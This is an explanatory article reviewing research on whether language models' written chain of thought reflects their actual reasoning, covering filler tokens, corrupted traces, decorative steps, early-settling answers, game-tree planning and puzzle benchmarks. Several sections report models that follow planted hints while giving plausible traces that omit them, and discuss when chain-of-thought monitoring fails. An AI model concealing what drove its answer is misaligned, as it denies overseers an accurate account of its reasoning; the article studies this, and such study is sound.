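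Dots work here because the task splits into independent parts. The network can add 05 and 75 at one dot while it adds 75 and 22 at another, and the next layer can compare each sum with the rest of the list. The model learned to use dots only when its training also included written solutions that split the task up the same way. Solutions closer to human reasoning, in which later steps depend on earlier ones, didn't teach it to do so.

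Much larger models now benefit from dots without any such training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 questions such as "What is 93 plus Mozart's age when he died?" and allowed no written steps. DeepSeek V3's accuracy on such questions rose from 54% to about 72% with a hundred or more dots between the question and the answer. On small systems of equations, it rose from 31% to 61%. A Qwen model of comparable size improved only a little on one task and not at all on addition.

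Brauer and colleagues also recovered intermediate values of the calculation, such as Mozart's age, 35, from the network's internal activity at the dots in 82% to 94% of cases. They then took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the internal state at the dots from one question to the other. The answer to the question the state came from rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

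So a capable model can do some multi-step reasoning with no readable trace, and a chain of thought may help partly by giving the model extra room to compute. But dots can't fully replace words. A dot is the same token whatever the network has just computed, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer. Later positions can use what the network computed at a dot only in layers above the one where it was computed. Brauer and colleagues saw this difference in DeepSeek V3. When the model used dots, the intermediate values formed in the same order of layers as when it answered immediately, but spread over more positions. When it wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down.

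### Traces from the wrong maze

Kambhampati's group tested whether the meaning of the text matters by training models on traces from the wrong problems. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models with 0.5 billion weights from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces came from A*, a classic search algorithm that always expands the cell with the lowest value of

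f = g + h,

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. A cell 7 steps from the start, and 7 columns and 5 rows from the goal, gets f = 7 + 12 = 19. The trace lists every cell that A* considers, with its costs, so a program can check whether a model's trace is a valid search. Nobody can do that with pages of ordinary English.

The researchers trained some models on mazes with correct traces, which are records of a search for a path. For other models, they swapped the traces between mazes, so each maze came with a record of a search through a different one. The models trained on swapped traces found paths about as well as the others, and did better on some kinds of maze that they hadn't trained on. Even models trained only on correct traces often wrote an invalid search and then a correct path. Reinforcement learning made the paths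 more accurate without reliably making the traces more valid.

Kambhampati and colleagues add that accuracy was high with all-correct or all-swapped traces and dipped only when training mixed the two. They suggest that a model needs a consistent pattern to fit and that the pattern doesn't have to mean anything. They also put the comparison with mumbling as a formula, in which the trace is an addition to the prompt, PA, that satisfies

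P(the model solves T given T + PA) > P(the model solves T given T alone),

where T is the task.

However, the experiment swapped traces in the training data and did not replace a working model's trace just before it answered. A model trained on irrelevant traces has to learn to find the path without relying on their meaning, perhaps by using their tokens as filler, like dots. So the experiment shows that a model can learn this task without meaningful traces, but not that a model with meaningful traces ignores their meaning.

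The maze models and Pfau and colleagues' model are also very small networks, trained on one or two kinds of puzzle and no ordinary language. DeepSeek's R1 learned how words relate to one another from an enormous amount of text before it was trained to reason, so it can gain much more from the meaning of what it writes. But Kambhampati and colleagues report a similar result with ready-made Llama and Qwen models. After further training on question answering, the models trained on wrong traces paired with right answers beat those trained on correct traces. This makes the finding less likely to be a peculiarity of mazes, though it still concerns what models can learn from.

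### Changing the text before the answer

Researchers can test whether a trained model uses its own trace by altering the trace and checking whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues cut traces short after each sentence and asked for an answer straight away. In other runs, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), a summary from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, reports that removing even the whole trace changed accuracy very little on easy tests. On difficult tests, cuts and mistakes caused large drops in accuracy, and early mistakes reduced it most.

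Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested the same idea on a larger scale. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B then gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school word problems, 22.3% on multiple-choice exam questions and 40.9% on a collection of harder reasoning tasks. The kind of corruption made little difference. When Jia and Mu altered only numbers, the rate rose from 3.9% on the word problems to 64.5% on multi-step arithmetic.

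These figures are harder to interpret when the model still gets the right answer. It may have ignored the corrupted step, or noticed the mistake and corrected it. An AI judge classified between 4% and 89% of these cases as ignoring the step, depending on its instructions. Two human annotators agreed on nearly every case and classified more of them as ignoring the step than the judge did under its standard instructions. A small reasoning model derived from R1 followed planted mistakes less often than the ordinary models did, which could mean that it relied less on its written reasoning or read it more critically.

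Difficulty also depends on the model. Gemma can recompute 2 × 3 on its own, so a wrong product in the text has little effect on its answer, but when it can't redo a step, it has to rely on what is written.

### How much does one step change the answer?

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, devised a score for the effect of a single reasoning step. For example, a problem might ask how many pencils a shop has left if it starts with 12 boxes of 8 and sells 30. The model writes that there are 12 boxes with 8 pencils in each, that 12 × 8 = 96, and that 96 − 30 = 66. It then checks that 66 + 30 = 96.

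To test the step "12 × 8 = 96", the researchers would stop the trace right after it, add the words "The final result is", and read off the probability that the model gives to 66. They would then change the step slightly, say to 98, and read off the probability again. They do this twice, once with the earlier text as the model wrote it and once with small errors in the earlier text, such as 13 boxes. The question itself stays the same. With invented probabilities, the results might be:

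| Earlier text | P(66), step intact | P(66), step altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Altered | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The score is the average size of the two differences:

½ × (|0.60| + |0.40|) = 0.50

The difference of 0.60 means the model needed this step even though the rest of the text was sound. The value of 0.40 means the step could move the model towards 66 even when the text before it was misleading. Zhao and colleagues measure both, since a step may look unnecessary merely because the earlier text already contains the same information.

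For the check at the end, the probability of 66 might be 0.97 whether or not the check is altered, as long as the earlier text is intact. With errors in the earlier text, it might be 0.06 with a correct check and 0.05 with an altered one, so the model barely uses the correct check it wrote, even though that check could have exposed the errors. The score is ½ × (0 + 0.01) = 0.005, low enough for Zhao and colleagues to call the step decorative.

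On a standard set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps in Qwen3.6-35B's traces scored this low for causal impact, compared with about 35% in Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Quanta Magazine's figure that 30% to 60% of steps have minimal causal impact comes from these results. When the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps, accuracy barely fell, but it dropped quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring ones. After they trained a smaller model on 300 shortened traces, it used 488 tokens per problem instead of 732, and its accuracy stayed at 88%.

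Many of these steps are therefore dispensable, but some may have been worth writing. A model may have to try an approach to learn that it fails, even if the final solution can leave that attempt out. Checking a correct result can also be worthwhile, even though it won't change the answer. The researchers did find more damaging cases, in which the model had made errors and ignored a correct check. They could recover up to about half of the lost answers by adjusting the network's internal activity so that it engaged with the check.

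*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) dealt with the problem of dead ends by letting the model continue reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter model derived from R1 restarted its reasoning 100 times from each sentence, both with the sentence in place and without it. The researchers then compared the final answers that followed the original sentence with those that followed a replacement with a different meaning.

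Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier idea changed the final answers most, and calculations changed them less. Forcing the model to answer immediately had suggested that calculations matter most. One problem shows how both findings can be true. Asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, the model began by saying that it has five digits and that each takes four binary digits, which leads to 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. Once the model has decided to multiply five by four, it will write 20 almost regardless of how it phrases the calculation, but a sentence that questions the plan can change the result.

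This seems to conflict with the finding that many self-checks are decorative, but the two studies covered different cases. Bogdan and colleagues chose ten problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and ignored every sentence after its answer had settled. Zhao and colleagues scored whole traces, often on problems that the models find easy. The evidence for anchors comes mainly from 20 traces by one modest-sized model, although the researchers tried their methods on other models too.

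### Models that know the answer before they finish

A reasoning model may keep writing long after its answer has settled. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which the answer settles in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to predict the final answer from the activity so far. They also interrupted the models and forced them to answer. Finally, they gave the unfinished reasoning to another language model and asked which answer, if any, the reasoning had reached.

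On multiple-choice exam questions that mostly need recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the text revealed the answer. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 went through all four options three times, although the probe had predicted its final answer with more than 90% confidence since the first step. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured how much faster the answer emerged from the probe than from the text. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on the exam questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was also smaller on the science questions, but fell less, from 0.435 to 0.227.

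Some of the apparent changes of mind were real. On one question about the programming language Python, R1 was leaning towards an answer that is right for Python 2. The probe's prediction changed at about the point where R1 wrote that the question concerned Python 3. Phrases expressing reconsideration or backtracking appeared about twice as often in traces where the probe's confidence was not high throughout as in traces where it was. But the internal change sometimes came before the words and sometimes after, and often the timing of the two had no clear relation.

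An answer that settles early isn't always a sign of pretence, because the training described above rewards correct answers but doesn't reward a model for stopping as soon as it has one. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) even uses this timing to estimate how hard a problem is for a model, by finding the earliest point in the trace from which the model can give the correct answer.

### What the text leaves out

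A trace can be necessary for the answer and still omit an important influence on it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and selected the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of its traces on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, the models gave plausible explanations that left out what had influenced them, as people did when explaining their choice among identical stockings.

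Later experiments give a more favourable picture, but their results depend heavily on the method. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight reasoning models followed a misleading hint. Only 11.8% of these cases had no acknowledgement of the hint in either the trace or the answer, although more than half of the answers alone did not acknowledge it. *Lie to Me* (2026) classified the same set of traces by two methods and found 69.7% faithful by one and 82.6% by the other, which is a reason to be suspicious of any single percentage.

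*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace which leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being false. When the researchers drew more traces for the same question, the chance that at least one mentioned the hint rose sharply if the hint was a professor's suggestion, but hardly changed for some other kinds of hint. They take this as evidence that the hint shapes the reasoning even in traces that don't mention it. This is a fair defence of the trace as a partial record, but it doesn't help someone who reads a single trace to find out why the model chose its answer.

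Models can also mislead when no one has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of questions in which exactly one answer should be yes. One pair was whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro, and the reverse. The river is in India and the salt flat is in Argentina, so the answers are no and yes. Gemini 2.5 Flash got the first question right 198 times out of 200, pointing out that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. But it also answered no to the reversed question 126 times out of 200. In one trace, it argued that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of each other.

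The researchers counted a pair only when the model showed this tendency strongly and systematically. GPT-4o-mini did so in 13.49% of pairs, DeepSeek R1 in 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget in 0.04%. Different wordings may lead a model to recall different facts, which would produce some contradictions without any rationalisation. Arcuschin and colleagues think this isn't the whole explanation, because probes could partly detect the leaning towards yes or no before the reasoning began. But the reasoning models' rates are so low that the experiment gives little support to the idea that they usually decide first and justify afterwards.

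Traces can affect the answer more in the same cases where they describe the model's reasoning less accurately. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models with a strong prior belief mostly gave the same answer with and without a trace, while unfaithful traces were more common when that belief was weak. A trace may therefore be accurate even if removing it would not change the answer.

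### When a model can't do without the text

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, is the main reply to these findings. METR suggests that researchers should think of a chain of thought more as a scratchpad for work that takes planning or memory than as the model's account of itself. A model can follow a hint that the answer is C without writing anything down. But if using the hint takes a long calculation, the model needs the scratchpad, and the calculation will probably appear there.

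In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot tested this with 11 models from 6 families, extending an earlier experiment by Emmons and colleagues. The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them. But when using the hint required computation, they gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint barely more often than they would have given that answer without it.

Chen and colleagues found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, which seems to conflict with this. But a hard question can come with an easy hint. A model that can't solve a graduate-level chemistry problem can still copy the letter C from a hint without writing any steps. Whether the model needs written steps depends on how much work its actual method takes, which may be much less than the question appears to require.

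The written reasoning therefore produces the answer to many hard questions but not to many easy ones, and more questions become easy as models improve. In experiments by Boppana and colleagues, the probe for a 1.5-billion-weight version of R1 began near chance on the exam questions and became accurate only in the second half of the trace. For the full model, with 671 billion weights, it was accurate almost at once. A smaller model may need written reasoning for a question that a larger one can answer without it.

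## Do the models look ahead, and do they act on what they foresee?

A reasoning model's choice can depend on some of its written steps but not on the ones that matter most for planning. In a game, for example, it might write that a move lets the opponent win and then play that move anyway. To test for this, researchers need a task in which they can separate the imagined consequences from the rest of the text and compare them with the model's choice. Board games suit this well because every imagined move has a definite place on the board.

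### From pages of text to a search tree

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 language models play each other at four-in-a-row. Players take turns placing pieces on any empty cell of a 4 × 9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. Each pair of models played four games, for a total of 1,404. The researchers avoided chess and Go because both are so common in training data that a model might play partly from memory.

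Closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 took part, but they return only summaries of their reasoning. The analysis therefore covers 9,696 traces from the 14 models with complete traces, including DeepSeek-R1 and several versions of Qwen and Kimi. GPT-5 read each trace and turned it into a search tree. If a trace considers playing at (2,4), expects a reply at (1,3) or (2,2), and also mentions (0,3) as a possible first move, the tree has two branches, one with two replies under it and one with none. Its breadth is 2, the number of first moves, and its depth is 2 plies, where a ply is a single move by one player.

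To check GPT-5's trees, a human annotator transcribed 140 of the traces. GPT-5's tree had the same depth as the annotator's in 98.6% of them and was identical in 75%. Trees that differed typically did so by one move. GPT-5 missed more moves at greater depths, but it also added more that weren't there, so its trees weren't systematically too shallow.

Models with larger trees won more games. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B built larger trees and won more often at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one. The network was the same at both settings, so the extra deliberation probably explains the extra wins.

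However, the trees were shallow. The average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies across models, with a mean of 1.78, so a typical trace went no further than the opponent's reply. When Chen and colleagues used breadth and depth together to predict how often a model won, breadth helped the prediction but depth added nothing. A comparison of 14 models could easily miss a modest effect of depth, but this one found no evidence that the stronger models won by looking further ahead.

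### Three ways to use a tree

The researchers next asked which parts of the tree affected the move. They started with a function that gives a quick evaluation of any position s:

h(s) = w₀ (c_self − c_opp) + Σ wᵢ (C_self nᵢ,self − C_opp nᵢ,opp)

Here c measures how close a player's pieces are to the centre. Each nᵢ counts one kind of pattern that could still become four in a line: two adjacent pieces, two with a gap, three, or a finished four. The weights w set the value of each feature. C_self and C_opp let a player's threats count for more or less depending on whose turn it is.

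A player could combine these evaluations with the tree in several ways:

- The myopic rule applies h to the position right after each candidate move and ignores everything deeper, so V(s) = h(s).
- The full-tree rule, known as minimax, applies h at the end of each branch and works backwards. Where the opponent is to move, V(s) = min V(s′), because the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the player. Where the player is to move, V(s) = max V(s′).
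- The discounted rule mixes the two. Where the opponent is to move, V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ min V(s′), with max in place of min on the player's own turns. The weight γ runs from 0, which gives the myopic rule, to 1, which gives minimax.

Suppose move A looks worth 0.6, but the opponent's best reply reduces it to 0.1. Move B looks worth 0.5, and the best reply reduces it only to 0.4. A myopic player picks A, while a player who uses the full tree picks B. Under the discounted rule, A is worth 0.6 − 0.5γ and B is worth 0.5 − 0.1γ. These are equal when γ is 0.25, so the player picks B only if foreseen replies count for more than a quarter of the evaluation.

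The researchers fitted the weights and γ separately to each language model's moves. The rules give each candidate move a probability proportional to exp(V), so a higher value makes a move more likely.

### The myopic rule fits best

Every rule that used the tree predicted moves better than a baseline that scored every legal move without it, so what a model wrote was informative about what it would play. But the myopic rule fitted better than minimax for all 13 models with enough data. On turns where the two rules disagreed and one of them predicted the move correctly, the myopic rule was correct 1,236 times and minimax 512 times. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. In the example above, all the models would tend to play A.

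That result depends partly on how the rules evaluate a position. When Chen and colleagues replaced the patterns with more general features, γ stayed at zero for ten models but rose to 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for the other three. A player with a γ of 0.44 would choose B. The myopic rule still beat minimax for every model, so it's safer to say that the models gave written look-ahead little weight than that they gave it none.

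Minimax may also have been at a disadvantage because the trees were sparse. If a trace includes the opponent's reply to move A but no reply to move B, minimax scores A after the opponent's best reply and B before any reply. Models probably write more replies to the moves they take most seriously, so minimax would mark down the moves they were likely to play. A model could also use look-ahead in a simpler way, such as checking that its favourite move doesn't lose at once, and still look myopic in this comparison.

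### Removing the look-ahead from the trace

A causal test avoids some of these problems. Another language model labelled every paragraph of three models' reasoning traces with the candidate move it belonged to and how many moves ahead it went. The researchers then removed selected paragraphs, ended the reasoning and had the original model choose a move again.

| Paragraphs removed | How often the move changed |
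|---|---|
| Final decision only | 0.0–2.1% |
| Final decision and the largest branch about a rejected move | 0.0–1.2% |
| Final decision and the whole branch about the chosen move | 32.0–60.2% |
| The same, but with paragraphs about the first move alone put back | 2.5–4.5% |
| The same, but with paragraphs about the opponent's replies also put back | 2.1–3.7% |

The written reasoning affects the model's choice, since removing the branch about the chosen move often led it to choose a different one. But restoring only the paragraphs about the first move brought back the original choice in nearly every case. Also restoring the opponent's replies made almost no further difference.

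This is the best evidence for the critics' claim that models write look-ahead without using it, but it has a weakness. A paragraph that sums up a branch, such as "so (2,4) looks strong", may mention only the first move. The researchers would then have put it back with the other first-move paragraphs, and with it any verdict the look-ahead had produced. In such cases the imagined replies might have influenced the choice even though the researchers had removed the paragraphs describing them.

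Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model might ignore its own look-ahead. The network may be bad at carrying values back through a long text, or it may rely on spotting immediate threats. The models that gave more weight to their opponent's threats did win more games. Ignoring deep lines could also be sensible if a model often loses track of the pieces after three imagined moves, since its evaluation of the resulting position would then be unreliable. Training also does little to discourage a model from writing lines it doesn't use.

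The study covers one game and models from 2025 or earlier. The leading closed models have improved a great deal since then, but outside researchers can't repeat the pruning test on them.

### How far ahead do people look?

For comparison, Chen and colleagues cite a human planning depth of 4 to 6 plies in the same game. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) inferred this figure from people's moves. They wrote a program that searches a tree and sometimes overlooks a pattern, then adjusted it until its choices resembled those of a particular player. The planning depth is the length of the line of play that the program rates highest. The program predicted about 41% of people's moves in games it hadn't been fitted to, and its search also partly predicted how long they took and where they looked.

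When 30 people played over five sessions, their inferred planning depth rose by about a quarter of a ply per session. Their playing strength rose by about 90 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. Van Opheusden and colleagues attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention to what was on the board.

The human estimate is also uncertain. It is higher than what players reported and what earlier studies had found. The program often kept searching after its decision had settled, and the estimate fell when the researchers gave it a rule for stopping early. The program also planned later moves only loosely. Moreover, the human figure describes a silent search inferred from people's moves, while the 1.78 comes from moves that a language model wrote down. The better evidence for a difference is that tree search predicted people's moves better than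 the myopic rule did, while the myopic rule better predicted the language models' moves.

Beginners, by contrast, seem to look only a short way ahead. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 1,000 people and 121 board games, nearly all new to the participants. Before playing, people estimated how likely each side was to win. A simulated player that looked one step ahead explained 81% of the variation in these estimates, and one that searched about five steps explained 65%. The one-step player also generally matched the moves people made in their first game.

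It evaluates the position after each possible move and looks no deeper, much like the myopic rule. So language models playing an uncommon game resemble human novices, who do weigh their options. Only the models seem to write out deeper lines that then make little difference. They also could not improve with practice, because they began every turn with only the rules and the current board.

### Searching for the vital move in Go

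In a Go life-and-death problem, the player must find the move that saves or kills a group of stones. The move has to work against the opponent's strongest reply, so the player usually has to read several moves ahead. Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave language models 600 of these problems in *TsuGO*, sometimes with four candidate moves to choose from and sometimes with only the board.

They compared the models with two Go programs, each limited to 200 rounds of search per problem. One searched without having learned which moves are promising. The other, KataGo, guides its search with a neural network, as AlphaGo did.

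Like the four-in-a-row study, this one turned each trace into a tree. It then scored how well the model had directed its search:

Search efficiency = 100 × [0.5 (1 − W) + 0.3 F + 0.2 (1 − R)]

W is the share of the search spent on wrong first moves. F records whether the model considered the right move first, and R is higher the later the right move appears. If a model spends 60% of its search on wrong moves, doesn't start with the right one and has an R of 0.5, it scores 100 × (0.2 + 0 + 0.1) = 30. The scores on problems without suggested moves were:

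| System | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided search | 13.1 | 14.1 | 13.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 26.4 | 12.0 | 10.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.6 | 16.1 | 15.4 |
| KataGo | 53.3 | 47.8 | 41.5 |

Bai and colleagues conclude that language models fall between blind and guided search. This fits the results on easy problems, where Gemini solved 65% and KataGo 49%. But on medium problems, Gemini solved 21% and KataGo 46%, and the language models' search efficiency was close to that of blind search.

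The models still solved more of these problems than the unguided program did, with far smaller search trees. Kimi's trees had about 25 nodes, while the unguided program's had 7,000 to 11,000. The models' initial guesses about where to play are evidently useful, but when a guess is wrong, their search seldom corrects it.

However, we can't tell from the efficiency score whether a model acted on what it foresaw. A model that guesses the right move first and writes mostly about that move will score well even if none of the writing affects its choice. Gemini's score is also based on summaries of its reasoning. Search was only one source of failure. In some traces, the model misread coordinates or lost track of the stones, and looking further ahead won't help much if the model has the wrong board in mind.

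### A chess network that plans without writing

All of these trees come from text, but a network might also look ahead in its internal activity. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. Leela normally combines a neural network with a search, but the researchers studied the network alone, which reads a position once and returns a probability for every move.

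In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. If Leela chooses the knight move because it foresees the mate, its activity at h4 should matter before any piece has moved there. The researchers took about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't, and replaced Leela's activity at one square with its activity from a slightly altered position. At the square where the player's second move would land (h4 in the example), the average effect was large enough to cut the right move's probability from 50% to 13%. Most other squares mattered much less.

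A probe could also read the third ply from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found traces of moves up to the seventh ply, although the signal there was weak. Damaging the information about one promising line often made the network switch to another, which suggests it considers alternatives. The results varied a lot with the type of position.

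A critic replied that the network may simply recognise patterns that span several moves. A player who has seen thousands of knight sacrifices on g6 might know that the sacrifice needs a rook with access to h4, without working through what happens next. The critic tested the network on composed chess problems, which are unlike ordinary games, and found that its estimate of White's chances was hardly higher when it chose the winning move than when it missed it. The estimate should have been high if the network had foreseen the mate. Jenner answered that the network may have guessed the first move in many of these very hard problems, and accepted that look-ahead might account for only a small part of the network's strength.

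The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The experiments show look-ahead in a modest sense, since information about a particular future move affects the present choice, but they don't show a general procedure that would work equally well in unfamiliar positions.

Even when this internal look-ahead works, the network doesn't always act on it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's network would choose at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The usual signs of look-ahead were present in these cases too. When the researchers compared the positions after the two moves, the network's own estimate of its winning chances was higher for the right move 97% of the time.

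Most of the abandoned solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with quieter moves. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe moves. When they adjusted the network's internal activity to weaken that preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a newer Leela network slightly preferred a pawn capture to an immediate checkmate because it gave too much weight to defence.

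The chess results show that a network can look ahead without writing anything. Leela learned from games played with the help of a search, so its way of looking ahead may not carry over to language models, but researchers have seen a language model choose a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it. So a model playing four-in-a-row might foresee a reply without mentioning it in its trace. The myopic rule wouldn't detect this, because the foresight would already be part of how the model judged its first move.

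## Does the reasoning hold up on problems unlike the training data?

The chess network's look-ahead seemed weakest on composed problems, which differ from the games it learned from. Critics say reasoning models likewise do well on the kinds of problem they trained on but fail on other kinds, where a real reasoner would cope. The evidence seems mixed. In 2025, leading models couldn't finish a children's puzzle with ten discs. In November 2026, a mathematician working with a more recent model proved the Riemann hypothesis.

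Part of the conflict comes from different meanings of "unlike". A problem may be a new question of a familiar kind, need more steps than any example in training, or come in an unfamiliar form. A model can handle one of these and fail at another.

### Puzzles with adjustable difficulty

Published exams are a poor test of how models handle unfamiliar problems, because a model may have seen the questions before. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) reports that people scored higher on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, which suggests that the 2025 exam was easier, but the models scored lower. One possible reason is that their training data included the 2024 questions.

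The researchers, who worked at Apple, therefore used four puzzles whose size they could increase one step at a time:

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n discs from the first of three pegs to the last, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
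| River crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for n = 3 |
| Blocks world | Restack n blocks in a given order | Roughly proportional to n |

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on and off, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3, the model R1 was built on. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and a simulator checked every move.

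On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds failed completely on large ones. The traces show that on small puzzles the reasoning model often found the solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones. It reached the solution late on medium puzzles and never found it on large ones.

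Two further findings attracted the most attention. The models wrote longer traces as the puzzles grew, but near the size at which they began to fail, they wrote shorter ones, even though they had plenty of tokens left. And when the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle, which was tested for Tower of Hanoi and checker jumping, the models still failed at about the same sizes. Shojaee and colleagues found this remarkable because following an algorithm should take much less work than devising one.

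### Did the models fail, or did the test?

Within days, Lawsen (2025) published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which Claude Opus had written. One of its objections was correct. The river crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so Apple's researchers had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. Their revised paper leaves those cases out. However, the models had already been failing with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

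Lawsen also argued that the models failed because they reached their token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disc answer takes 40,950 tokens and a 13-disc answer takes 81,910, which is over the limit. But Lawsen acknowledged that most models failed before they reached nine discs. He suggested that they stopped early to limit length, and cited an output that broke off "to avoid making this too long". That would explain unfinished answers, but not the wrong moves that Shojaee and colleagues found. With eight discs, the first illegal or mistaken move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, long before length was a problem.

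When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution, rather than a list of the moves, several models succeeded with 15 discs, which take 32,767 moves. He had money for only a few trials. The result shows that the models knew the algorithm, but it is weak evidence of how they handle unfamiliar problems, because the program is a standard exercise in programming textbooks.

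### How small errors add up

Many critics of the Apple paper made a statistical argument. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of getting m moves right in a row is

P(all correct) = pᵐ.

Tower of Hanoi needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the exponent:

| Discs | Moves | Perfect run at 99.9% per move | Perfect run at 99.99% per move |
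|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |

A model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves would usually solve the Tower of Hanoi with five discs and almost always fail with twelve, because the larger puzzle takes far more moves. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, object that the Apple paper doesn't compare its results with the failures a constant error rate would produce. Without that comparison, a reader can't tell whether a model has stopped reasoning or just makes rare mistakes.

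The arithmetic also explains why giving the models the algorithm didn't help, since a copy of the method would not help models that were already using it and failing through slips. Shojaee and colleagues replied that supplying the algorithm also didn't help with checker jumping, whose solution is less well known. But the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle is a search that tries every legal move and backs up when it gets stuck. It doesn't specify the correct next move, so the model still had to do nearly all the searching itself.

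Yet a constant error rate can't explain everything. If a model typically makes its first mistake by move 45, that rate would have to be about 1.5% per move. The model would then complete the 31 moves of the five-disc puzzle only 63% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. So it became less accurate on each move as the puzzle grew. It also made about 100 correct moves with 10 discs but fewer than 50 with 12. A person carrying out the algorithm by hand would get tired, but two extra discs wouldn't make them slip sooner.

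The river crossing failures are even harder to dismiss. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time should complete 11 moves in about 99% of attempts, but Claude's answers typically broke a rule by about the fourth move. The puzzle has more choices at each step than Tower of Hanoi, although the whole search is small. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the web has few worked examples of the larger river crossings, which would have left the models little to learn from. The river crossing result is the paper's best evidence for the critics' claim because it links success to familiarity with the puzzle rather than to the length of the solution.

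The researchers also tested whether R1 failed because its tokens were picked partly at random. When they made it always take its most probable token, it still failed. With eight discs it did worse, succeeding in none of its attempts, compared with 18.2% with some randomness. This rules out bad luck in picking tokens as the main cause, but errors could still have accumulated, because the most probable token can also be wrong.

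### Letting the model run code

Khan and colleagues at Pfizer thought the models lacked tools, not the ability to reason. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini the river-crossing puzzle with five pairs and a three-person boat, without tools. It wrote a long trace and in some runs wrongly concluded that the puzzle was logically impossible. With a Python interpreter, it solved the puzzle for 20 pairs and a four-person boat. Its first plan was wrong, but it found the error by simulating the plan and switched to a method that worked. With the same interpreter, GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, wrote a plausible plan, ran it and returned an invalid solution.

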